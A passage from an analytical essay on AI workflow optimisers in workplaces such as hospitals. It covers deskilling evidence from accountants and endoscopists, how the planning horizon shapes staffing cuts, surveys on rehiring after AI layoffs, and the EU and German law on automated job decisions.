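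The clinicians wanted to know what the system had done, especially when it had changed something that affected a patient. They also wanted to know why it had acted, and one nurse asked what she could do if she disagreed. They asked for clear limits on what it could do without a person. In Mr Hall's case, if the ward nurse had received a message that the system had substituted a printed sheet for her conversation, she could have objected before he left the building.

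Most interviewees were more comfortable delegating scheduling and coordination than clinical judgements. Kelly's example of the swollen leg suggests that they may have misjudged which tasks to delegate, or that the answer varies by patient. Interviewees also expected to remain responsible for whatever the system did. One nurse pointed out that patients harmed by a mistake will come to the staff about it.

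Such systems were not yet routine where the participants worked, so most of their answers were predictions. Because participants volunteered, the study probably attracted people interested in AI, and the briefing may have shaped their answers. The interviews are better evidence of what clinicians would ask for than of how the software would change their jobs.

### From doing to checking

Many interviewees expected AI to save time on paperwork but use up some of that time in other ways. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse, who imagined monitoring the system instead of doing the tasks. Another worried that she could never relax after a shift because the system would still be running.

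Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that this already happens with simpler software that advises clinicians. If a program flags a patient as high risk, a nurse may have to look up the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even when she has just examined the patient. There can be dozens of alerts per shift in intensive care. If 40 alerts take a minute each, the nurse loses 40 minutes, which an estimate of time saved on notes would leave out. Modi collected no new data, but cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported heavier workloads and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

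Other evidence is more favourable. Mache and colleagues cite a 2026 review which found that software for writing up consultations reduced mental workload in some settings, while results for diagnostic software were mixed. MASAI also cut the number of readings without creating a comparable amount of new work. This may be because the trial's rule removed a task, whereas Modi's examples mostly concern hospitals that added software and kept all the old tasks. The saving isn't assured even in radiology. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* (2025) reports that using AI to sort examinations could greatly reduce radiologists' workload but could also fragment it and add work elsewhere.

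Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, advise heads of department to find out whether a new system makes radiologists' work easier or slows it down, and to remove systems that add nothing.

### Radiologists on staffing and autonomy

Researchers have also debated what radiology managers should do. In *Leadership in radiology in the era of technological advancements and artificial intelligence*, Wichtmann, Paech and colleagues (2025) expected AI to affect everything from workflow management to reporting, and to free radiologists for work that improves patient care. Hongnan Ye responded with a letter about blind spots concerning staff and organisation, and Wichtmann, Paech and colleagues (2026) replied in *Reply to the Letter to the Editor*.

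One of Ye's concerns was cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do mental work that people used to do themselves. Reports of deskilling among endoscopists have since made this concern more concrete. Wichtmann and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think training and supervision can manage it. They point out that radiologists have used software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms for more than 20 years, and that some studies find radiologists trust AI too little. But they also cite the experiment in which deliberately wrong suggestions misled radiologists.

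In their reply, Wichtmann and colleagues agree with Ye that AI will make some performance measures less useful. If software helps everybody produce fast and accurate reports, speed and accuracy no longer show who is good at the job. They would look instead at how radiologists handle ambiguous cases, question the software's output and talk to other doctors. An optimiser that uses reports per hour to work out how many radiologists a department needs would leave out these contributions, which they expect to matter most. They do not say how many radiologists a department should keep, or how it should decide.

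On autonomy, they stress that radiologists who use such software remain responsible for the final diagnosis. But responsibility for a diagnosis is different from control over one's work. A physician in the German interviews expected to answer for any mistakes but still feared losing control as the system made more of the decisions. A radiologist could still sign every report while software determined which images she read, in what order, and how long she had for each.

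Wichtmann and colleagues expect AI to take on more of these operational tasks, such as sorting the list of waiting scans and drafting reports. Their paper, the interviews, the screening trial and the staffing studies do not document any clinical system that eliminated a staff position on its own. The closest example is the screening trial, MASAI, in which the software's score determined which examinations were read by one radiologist instead of two. People wrote that rule and tested it on patients, and the software did not control how many radiologists the clinics employed.

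## Loss of human understanding of the work

If interval cancers had risen in the MASAI trial, the clinics could have gone back to two readers. They still employed radiologists who had done second readings, everybody knew what a second reading was for, and the researchers were counting the missed cancers. An organisation without those advantages may be unable to restore a step it has cut, because nobody can still perform it, nobody knows why it existed, or nobody can tell that the new workflow is failing.

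In an outpatient office, for example, a clerk who rings family doctors might learn which phrases in a doctor's letter suggest more worry than the form shows. The hospital loses this tacit knowledge when she leaves. When software takes over a task but the staff stay, they lose the skill more slowly, a process called deskilling.

Her colleagues may not know why she made the calls. A new manager who finds an old instruction to "phone the practice if unclear" may well delete it if nobody recorded what "unclear" meant or what had gone wrong to prompt the instruction.

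The clerk was also the person most likely to hear about problems, since family doctors complained to her when an appointment came too late. With her gone, they may complain to a general inbox or give up, while the cost per referral stays 12% lower. Losing this source of warnings does the most damage, because a hospital that doesn't notice urgent letters going astray has no reason to look for the missing skill or its purpose.

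A written procedure helps less if software keeps changing the workflow. Suppose an optimiser changes a random 5% of an office's steps every month. After a year, 54% of the steps still match the manual (0.95^12), and after two years 29% do. The software can print a new diagram after each change, so staff can look up what happens now, but the reasons for each step are harder to keep current. For example, clerks might check letters for missing test results because the booking team can't see the laboratory's system. If a later redesign merges the two teams, someone has to work out whether the check still matters.

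### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), she writes that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support.

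The tasks left to people tend to be the hard ones. An operator who takes over from a failing system needs the skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct. Such skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years only monitoring the system may perform like a beginner when it fails.

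In the outpatient office, software might book 98% of the 20,000 referrals and pass the 400 it can't interpret to a clerk. She used to read all of them, so she learned what an ordinary referral looked like. Now she sees only about eight a week, all of them unusual, and a new colleague would never see an ordinary one.

Bainbridge was writing about equipment that can go wrong within minutes. Office staff can often take a day to look something up or ask a colleague, so the same loss of practice may matter less to them.

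### The accountants who had to start again

When a Finnish accounting firm stopped using a piece of software, it discovered how much its staff had forgotten. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first reported the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). They gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), based on 25 interviews with 16 people.

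The software handled depreciation, the yearly loss in value of assets such as buildings and machinery. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Accountants have to track the difference, or it builds up over years into a mismatch that is hard to trace. The rules offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

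From 2008, the firm's accountants entered the price of each item and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation and produced a form that matched the tax office's own. In 2015 the firm dropped the software to run everything on one standard system, which lacked these functions. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and several times they did not know how to calculate or report the depreciation.

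They also did not know everything the old software had done, so they could not specify all the features they needed when the firm was planning the change. According to one accountant, the planners left out a function they took for a "luxury feature". It had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, and for months nobody did this work.

The tax agency and clients eventually asked why the balance sheets did not match. The employee responsible for maintaining the team's expertise had left soon after the decision to drop the software, and the firm had to hire the old supplier's consultants to trace the error.

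No one had noticed the loss because the software worked so well. The submitted figures would have been correct whether or not the accountant understood the report. The tax office had fewer questions, and when it did ask, the software usually supplied the answer, which one accountant copied and pasted. Another often stopped listening during training because the software would incorporate any change in the law anyway. Managers encouraged most of the staff to take outside courses but did not require it, and never assessed their skills.

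To recover their skills, the accountants opened old client files in the discontinued program and worked backwards from its results. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write new manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

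Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and the researchers asked them what they remembered instead of testing their skills. One of the four had never done the work by hand before the software arrived, so she had little skill to lose. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm used the software, "over a decade" in the first and seven years in the second. The case is good evidence that a competent firm can miss a loss of skill for years, but it can't show how often this happens.

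The firm's case only partly supports premise 5, that such losses are hard to reverse. The firm recovered, but it still had most of its accountants, access to the old program and a supplier willing to help. If it had cut the accountants' jobs when the software arrived, it would have had fewer people to retrain. A tax agency also checked the firm's figures, whereas no outside body checks whether a clerk has phoned a family doctor.

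*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager still thought the software highly beneficial. He may be right, since several years of saved work could outweigh two difficult years, but the published accounts do not quantify either.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

A study of colonoscopy came closer to measuring skill, which the accounting interviews did not do. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

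*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The comparison covers about three months before the introduction and three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

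| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means adenomas were found in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

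The study's weakness is its comparison over time, because other things changed along with the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time searching, but the researchers had no data on how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do much of the searching. The patients examined after the change were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

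Some of the fall may also be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the overall decline. For the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. However, the rate fell at all four centres.

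The rate with the software on is also hard to interpret. It was higher than with the software off but lower than before the software arrived, although that drop could be due to chance. Crowded schedules, different patients or less careful searching by endoscopists could have lowered both rates. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

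Even if AI caused the decline, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they had to work without AI. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study did not follow the endoscopists long enough to test this. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". The Polish results don't yet establish that AI deskills endoscopists, but they justify the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues ask for, in which each doctor would work for periods with and without AI.

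### Rohde's account of lost capability

The accountants and endoscopists kept their jobs. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that the damage is greater when companies use AI to replace people. His argument has five steps:

1. AI produces plausible work.
2. Managers conclude from the work that AI has replaced the skill behind it.
3. They hire fewer people, reduce staffing and depend more on outside suppliers.
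4. The remaining staff spend more time checking output, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer beginners learn the trade.
5. As many companies do this, whole industries become fragile.

Rohde calls the mistaken conclusion in step 2 "masking" and the later loss of skill "erosion". The distinction is useful because the two can be years apart. At the accounting firm, correct tax forms hid the loss of skill until the software was gone.

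He presents the paper as a conceptual synthesis, without new data, and most of its evidence comes from software development. He cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is better evidence for masking, although it concerns programmers rather than managers who cut staff.

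For step 3, Rohde cites announcements such as Amazon's June 2025 statement that AI would reduce its corporate workforce in the coming years. These show that executives use AI to justify smaller workforces, but not that their companies then lost know-how. His best example of lost capability does not involve AI. US federal agencies still run essential systems written in old programming languages, and a shortage of people who can maintain them increases risk and cost.

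Rohde also discusses contrary evidence from Google's DORA research programme, which reports that many teams produce more with AI, especially if their engineering practices were already good. He accepts this but replies that a tool can help a skilled team without being able to replace it. The distinction is fair, but he cites no study that measured what an organisation's staff understood before and after AI replaced some of them. His link between staff cuts and lost capability therefore rests on argument. The accounting case, which he does not cite, supports his point about hidden loss better than most of his own examples do.

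Rohde suggests that companies ask whether AI increases or decreases the number of people who understand their systems. If the accounting firm had asked this before 2015, it might have noticed how much depended on one employee.

### What organisations never knew, and what they can forget

Managers may never have understood the old workflow, and process mining can show them waste they had missed, such as time spent waiting for the next batch. An organisation may therefore understand its work better after studying its logs than it did before.

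Even with an accurate map of a workflow, somebody still has to find out the reasons for the steps, and managers have to look at the results. If an optimiser reads the log and changes the workflow on its own, the organisation can have such a map without any of its staff having studied it.

Some knowledge isn't worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars don't need to do. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Ford no longer used invoices, so it presumably lost nothing when its clerks got out of practice at resolving mismatched ones.

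The accountants' skill, by contrast, was still needed, because somebody had to allocate the depreciation and the accountants remained legally responsible for the result. Before letting a skill go, an organisation can therefore ask whether the work is no longer needed or whether software now does it. If software does it, the organisation depends on the supplier, which gains bargaining power as the organisation forgets how to do the work.

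Losing skill may still be worthwhile if the software does the job better. In its reactions to the colonoscopy study, the UK's Science Media Centre reported one view that, in effect, lost skill doesn't matter if doctors and AI together find more cancer. It also reported the reply that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. How much skill a supervisor needs to catch such mistakes is still unclear and probably varies by task.

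Organisations can also write down what people know before it disappears. The accounting case partly supports this, because the old program's manual and files helped the accountants relearn the work. But the same program had always included explanations of its calculations, and the accountants had rarely opened them. The documents were useful once the accountants had a reason to read them. Documents also preserve facts and rules better than the judgement that comes from practice. The outpatient clerk could write "ring the doctor if the letter seems worried", but a new clerk would still need to see many letters to recognise a worried one.

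Practice could preserve some of what documents can't. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, guidance for the health service last reviewed in 2023, suggests that staff might handle a proportion of cases manually. This would keep their skills in use and provide a human result to compare with the AI's. The guidance doesn't specify a proportion, but the Polish study suggests that a small one might not be enough. In the period studied after AI arrived, the endoscopists still performed 47% of their examinations without it. If the fall in detection was due to deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it.

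## Loss of long-term planning

The Finnish accountants lost a skill they once had. If an organisation cuts junior posts, the people who would have learned the skill never join. Today's junior staff will be the experienced staff in a few years, but a workflow optimiser that covers only the next year or two will count them mainly as a cost.

### How the planning horizon changes the answer

If a change has only financial effects, an optimiser's objective function (its scoring formula) usually adds up each year's saving minus that year's cost:

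Score = (s₁ − c₁)/(1 + r) + (s₂ − c₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (s_H − c_H)/(1 + r)^H

Here s is the saving and c is the cost in each year. The discount rate, r, makes later money count for less. H is the planning horizon in years. The sum stops at year H, so any cost after that doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a hospital cuts junior posts and saves £400,000 a year. The experienced staff manage for three years. Then some of them leave, nobody is ready to replace them, and from the fourth year the shortage costs £900,000 a year in agency fees and overtime.

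| Year | Saving | Cost of shortage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400,000 | £0 | £400,000 |
| 2 | £400,000 | £0 | £800,000 |
| 3 | £400,000 | £0 | £1,200,000 |
| 4 | £400,000 | £900,000 | £700,000 |
| 5 | £400,000 | £900,000 | £200,000 |
| 6 | £400,000 | £900,000 | −£300,000 |
| 7 | £400,000 | £900,000 | −£800,000 |
| 8 | £400,000 | £900,000 | −£1,300,000 |

The cut gains £1.2m over three years, and would gain the same amount even if the shortage cost £9m a year. Over eight years it loses £1.3m. It still produces a small gain over five years, so a hospital that believed it was planning fairly far ahead could approve it.

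Discounting reduces later costs gradually instead of removing them. At a rate of 10%, with payments at the end of each year, the £900,000 in year 4 counts as about £615,000, and the eight-year loss shrinks to about £430,000. The result turns positive only at rates above about 21%, where a pound in year 8 counts as 22p. A finance director who chose such a rate would probably have to defend it, but a three-year horizon may be a default setting that nobody has discussed.

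Junior posts are likely to be cut. The language model that redesigned civil service teams cut them by a larger proportion than any other grade. In Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a survey of 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, 31.5% said AI-related cuts had affected entry-level roles most, while 15.6% said mid-level roles.

### Choosing a longer horizon

The obvious reply is that the hospital can change the planning horizon H from 3 years to 8 in a few seconds. It is much harder to make a manager care about year 8 if she expects to change jobs in year 2.

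Human managers are often short-sighted too. Sonali Fenner, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, says companies typically lay people off because their boards want to see a return on AI spending. ITPro's *Replacing workers with AI?* reports research by the advisory firm Gartner in which only 19% of firms said they had practices to help leaders understand how work is changing, assess AI's impact and align staffing with business goals. Gartner's Caitlyn McDonough says many organisations decide how many people to let go before they know what the work will require. An optimiser with a written three-year horizon may well plan better than such managers.

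But a longer horizon helps only if the formula includes the later cost. If it includes the £400,000 annual saving but not the shortage, extending the horizon to eight years raises the apparent gain from £1.2m to £3.2m. The event log doesn't contain the missing cost, because the shortage hasn't happened yet. Somebody has to estimate it, which requires knowing that junior staff replace experienced ones, how long they take to learn and how many people usually leave. The estimate can be rough, because the hospital mainly needs to know whether the shortage is likely to cost more or less than £640,000 a year, the level at which the cut breaks even over eight years, before discounting.

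The hospital could also keep the three-year horizon and add a terminal value, a single figure for the state the change leaves the organisation in after three years. Years 4 to 8 bring another £2m in savings and £4.5m in shortage costs, so the terminal value would be −£2.5m and the total would again be a loss of £1.3m. Estimating the terminal value requires the same knowledge of how people learn the job.

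Given how fast AI has improved, there is a serious possibility that it will be able to do the experienced staff's work by year 4 and the shortage will never come. If the hospital puts the chance of this at 29%, the expected result of the cut over eight years is about zero, and at any higher chance it is positive. But the hospital can't wait until year 4 to find out, because if junior staff need three years to become experienced, restoring their posts at the start of that year would leave it short of experienced people until year 7. Keeping some of the junior posts would partly protect it against that shortage.

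### Improving the work or changing it

The organisation theorist James March distinguished exploitation, which means using and refining known methods, from exploration, which means looking for new ones. He pointed out in 1991 that the returns from exploration are less certain and usually take longer to arrive, so organisations tend to neglect it.

In the outpatient office, exploitation might mean booking appointments faster, while exploration might mean letting family doctors message a specialist for advice so that some patients don't need an appointment. The office's log contains only referrals, so an optimiser working from it can compare ways of handling referrals but has no data on what would happen if doctors sent fewer.

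A short planning horizon also makes it harder to justify the trial that would produce the data. Suppose the trial costs £30,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, and that success saves £100,000 a year from year 3. The expected saving is £20,000 over three years, which is less than the trial costs, but £120,000 over eight years.

Deciding what an organisation should do is an even larger choice. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) borrow a comparison from earlier strategy researchers, in which strategy is designing and building a car, the business model is the car, and tactics are how one drives it. In their example, the airline Ryanair charges passengers for priority boarding, a tactic that makes sense only because the company had already decided to sell cheap flights without extras.

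Software can do some exploring by itself. Bohnsack and de Wet imagine a system that tests 100 small price changes an hour, which could work because customers respond at once. A hospital could not use such a short experiment to find out whether it will have enough experienced staff in year 4.

### Can planning be delegated?

Bohnsack and de Wet expect companies to delegate much of their planning to AI. In what they call an autonomous business model, AI agents do most of the work of creating a product or service, delivering it and earning money from it, with little continuing human involvement. Companies would first use AI to support decisions in a few departments, then to run operations under human supervision, and eventually to adapt the business itself. By then they would also have handed over parts of their strategic reasoning, such as drawing conclusions from data and running experiments.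 People would set goals and limits and deal with exceptions.

Supporters of automation argue largely from competition. A system that learns from every sale improves as it operates, and a rival can't copy it without similar data. If one company's software can answer a competitor's price change within seconds, a company that waits for a meeting to change its prices will fall behind.

There is little evidence for this. Bohnsack and de Wet discuss Swan AI, a startup whose software finds and contacts potential customers for other businesses. Its three founders aim to reach $30m in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone, but this is only a target, and the software covers only the early stages of a sale. Their other example is an imagined future Ryanair. They say managers at the real Ryanair still decide where to expand and how to respond to a price war. They also warn that errors could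 spread quickly and that a firm whose routines rewrite themselves becomes "more opaque".

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)*, argue by contrast that management is more than a list of functions that software could take over, because people, technology and organisational rules constantly shape one another. AI can help an organisation do things efficiently, but in their view judging "what is worth doing" stays human because it involves interpretation, politics and values. For example, a hospital that can afford either shorter waits for hip operations or another mental health clinic has no neutral unit for comparing them, and somebody has to answer to the patients who lose out.

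Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument without new data. Even if they are right that this judgement can't be reduced to optimisation, people may still stop exercising it. If a board always accepts the option with the highest score, the scoring formula determines what counts as worth doing, even if nobody intended that.

The two positions overlap, since Bohnsack and de Wet also leave goals to people and add in a footnote that human judgement remains the final authority. The positions differ on how much of the reasoning behind a goal people can safely give up. For example, a hospital board might ask for the lowest cost per referral with no wait longer than six weeks. The goal is clear and the limit is sensible, but it takes someone who knows the work to tell the board that it also needs a limit on missed urgent letters. Neither paper tests whether people who no longer plan the work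 can still set good goals for it.

Some managers have begun to delegate work to AI copies of themselves on a small scale. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes managers using these copies for "routine and strategic work", though the examples are mostly attending meetings, exchanging information and helping with decisions. In six workshops, 23 managers and workers imagined how this might develop, and both groups worried about accountability.

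### Regret and rehiring

Researchers would have to follow companies for years to test whether AI-related cuts damage long-term planning. The available evidence is mostly surveys and forecasts about companies regretting cuts and rehiring staff, and press reports often don't distinguish the surveys from the forecasts.

The best-known figure is that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, attributes it to the research firm Forrester, and ITPro reports it from Forrester's predictions for 2026. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) had already given the same percentage. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, commissioned a survey of 1,163 business leaders, of whom 39% had made people redundant because of AI. Of that group, 55%, or about 250 people, admitted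 to wrong decisions about the redundancies. Forrester may have reached the same number independently, but it is safer not to count the two as separate findings. Admitting a wrong decision is also weaker than regretting the layoffs altogether, since a leader may think the company cut the right number of posts but chose the wrong people.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, but will rehire offshore or at lower wages. According to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, Gartner expects half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI to rehire for similar work by 2027. That may be few companies, because only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed had reduced headcount, according to TechSpot. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) covers a newer forecast,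 from October 2026. In ITPro's more detailed account, the forecast is that by 2029 employers will rehire about 30% of the people they replaced with AI, typically at greater cost.

These are percentages of layoffs, companies and employees respectively, so they can't be compared directly. A company that cut 100 posts and refilled one would count towards Gartner's half. Rehiring also may not restore the knowledge a company lost. Forrester has since predicted that customer-experience staffing will rise by 20% after "overzealous cuts", but it expects companies to hire data scientists and AI designers, who won't know what the previous staff knew.

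In a Careerminds survey, 32.9% of the HR professionals said their organisation had lost critical skills and expertise with the people it laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. More than half (54.6%) found that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Only 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, though another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them.

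Careerminds, which sells outplacement and workforce-planning services, overstates its results. It claims in its headline that 75% of organisations found that the redundancies "cost more than they saved". In the results, 30.9% said rehiring had cost more than the cuts saved, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead.

Survey estimates of how common rehiring is also vary. In the Careerminds survey, 68% of organisations that made AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles. In Orgvue's 2026 research, reported by TechIntelPro, only 32% of organisations that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings had rehired anyone. Different samples and questions may explain some of the gap, but neither figure is reliable enough to use as a general rate.

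It is also hard to tell which cuts AI caused. Gartner (2026) attributes only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. But employers gave AI as the reason for more than 120,000 US job cuts in 2026, about 21% of the year's total, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by Inc. Russia. Some of the difference may reflect a real increase between the two years. However, 69% of HR leaders in Orgvue's 2026 research said that companies use AI to justify broader changes, and IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs* describes companies that presented job losses as part of an AI transformation before they had meaningfully deployed AI.

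If a company cut jobs because sales were weak and blamed AI, its later rehiring may show only that sales recovered. Workers may not know the real reason either. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports a survey for the recruitment company SHL in which nearly one in five US workers said that they had lost their job to AI and that their employer had then asked them back. Across the US workforce, that would be about 30 million people, which is incompatible with 120,000 announced cuts.

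The cause is clearer in some individual cases. According to ITPro, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced more than 40 customer service staff with an AI chatbot, found that it couldn't do the job adequately, and reversed the cuts. Customers who can't get an answer tend to ring again or complain, so a bank can notice this kind of failure quickly.

Other employers also seem to have reversed cuts quickly. In the Careerminds survey, 52.1% said their organisation had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. This is some evidence against the claim that such losses are hard to reverse, but it covers only mistakes that were noticed early. A company that cut its junior posts at the start of 2025 will not reach year 4 until 2028.

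## What the law requires when software reshapes or removes jobs

Employers might discover some of their mistakes earlier if they had to give reasons before cutting a post. Whether the law requires this depends on the country and, in most places, on whether the employer is redesigning the work or dismissing a person.

Suppose a manager approves merging the outpatient office's two clerical roles, and the hospital dismisses one of the eight clerks. The clerk would want to know whom the hospital had to inform, who can demand reasons or object, and whether these rights and duties apply to the merger or only to her dismissal. The answers depend partly on whether the software compared the clerks with one another or only calculated the office's costs.

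### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 4, on employment, includes systems intended to make decisions that affect the terms or termination of a working relationship, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to evaluate their performance.

Software that ranked the eight clerks for dismissal would clearly be on the list, but software that only merged their roles might not be. The hospital could argue that it bought a tool for redesigning a process, and the clerk could answer that removing a post affects the terms of somebody's work. Who is right depends partly on the supplier, whose instructions and sales material largely determine the system's intended purpose. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but never those that profile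 individuals.

If the optimiser is high-risk, Article 26(7) requires the hospital to notify the affected workers and their representatives before using it at work, but gives them no right to see or discuss its proposals. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That would rule out a reviewer who has no power to refuse a proposal, but the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each post.

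Article 86 gives the clerk a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. She has this right even when a manager decides, if the manager acted on the system's output and the decision seriously affected her. Courts will have to decide whether "12% lower cost per case" is a sufficient explanation, which may take a while because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

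### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example where the person has explicitly consented, but the person usually still has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

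The word "solely" is a problem for the clerk because a manager signed the decision. The Amsterdam ruling against Uber shows that a symbolic signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay and passed the score to a bank, which refused the loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency, which did, hadn't formally made the decision.

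If managers nearly always dismiss whoever an optimiser ranks lowest, the ranking could be a decision in the same sense. The 12% figure fits less well because it describes an office and can be calculated without any clerk's name. An event log contains personal data, but a proposal based on it may still concern a post rather than the person who holds it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used their data. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not. A company that claims a trade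 secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

A clerk with this right might learn only that the optimiser had used her salary, not whether anybody had considered her calls to family doctors.

### Consultation in Europe

Consultation laws apply whether or not software played a part in the job cuts. Under the EU's collective redundancies directive, an employer planning mass dismissals must give workers' representatives its reasons in writing and discuss how to avoid some of the dismissals. Each member state sets the threshold at either 20 dismissals within 90 days or a number within 30 days that rises with the size of the workplace, from 10 where there are more than 20 workers to 30 where there are 300 or more.

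Cutting one clerk's job is far below either threshold, while cutting 80 jobs at one site in a month would exceed both. An optimiser that removed two posts a month from the same site would never reach either threshold, even though it would also have removed 80 posts after 40 months. The directive also doesn't apply to workers in public administrative bodies, which may put many public hospitals outside it.

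Another directive, from 2002, applies to the redesign itself. It requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult employee representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how they organise work. Merging two roles in an office of eight may not count as a substantial change.

Germany has stronger rules. In a private hospital with an elected works council, management must inform the council in good time about planned work processes, expressly including the use of AI. It must also discuss the effects on staff early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary, and the employer pays. A council member could therefore ask, before the merger takes place, who will ring the family doctors.

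Management must also give the council its reasons before dismissing even one person, or the dismissal is void. The council then has a week to object, for example because the clerk could fill another post after retraining. If the council objects on proper grounds and the clerk sues, she can usually demand to keep working until the case ends.

The council cannot veto the merger, and German courts generally accept a reorganisation unless it is plainly unreasonable or arbitrary. But when a reorganisation does little more than remove a post, labour courts expect the employer to show which work has disappeared and how the remaining staff will do the rest without working excessive hours. The 12% figure does not show either of these things. To prepare this evidence properly, a hospital would have to list what the clerk did, which is most of what an explanation requires. However, many German workplaces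 have no works council, and the rules on unfair dismissal exempt the smallest employers.

EU member states must write the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026, which will give people who work through platforms such as Uber more specific rights. A human must then make any decision to close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The platform must also inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes how it uses them.

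Rules for platform workers don't protect a clerk who doesn't work for a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for workplaces in general on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or assess staff. The request does not bind employers, and the Commission can decline it if it gives reasons.

### California's limits on dismissal by software

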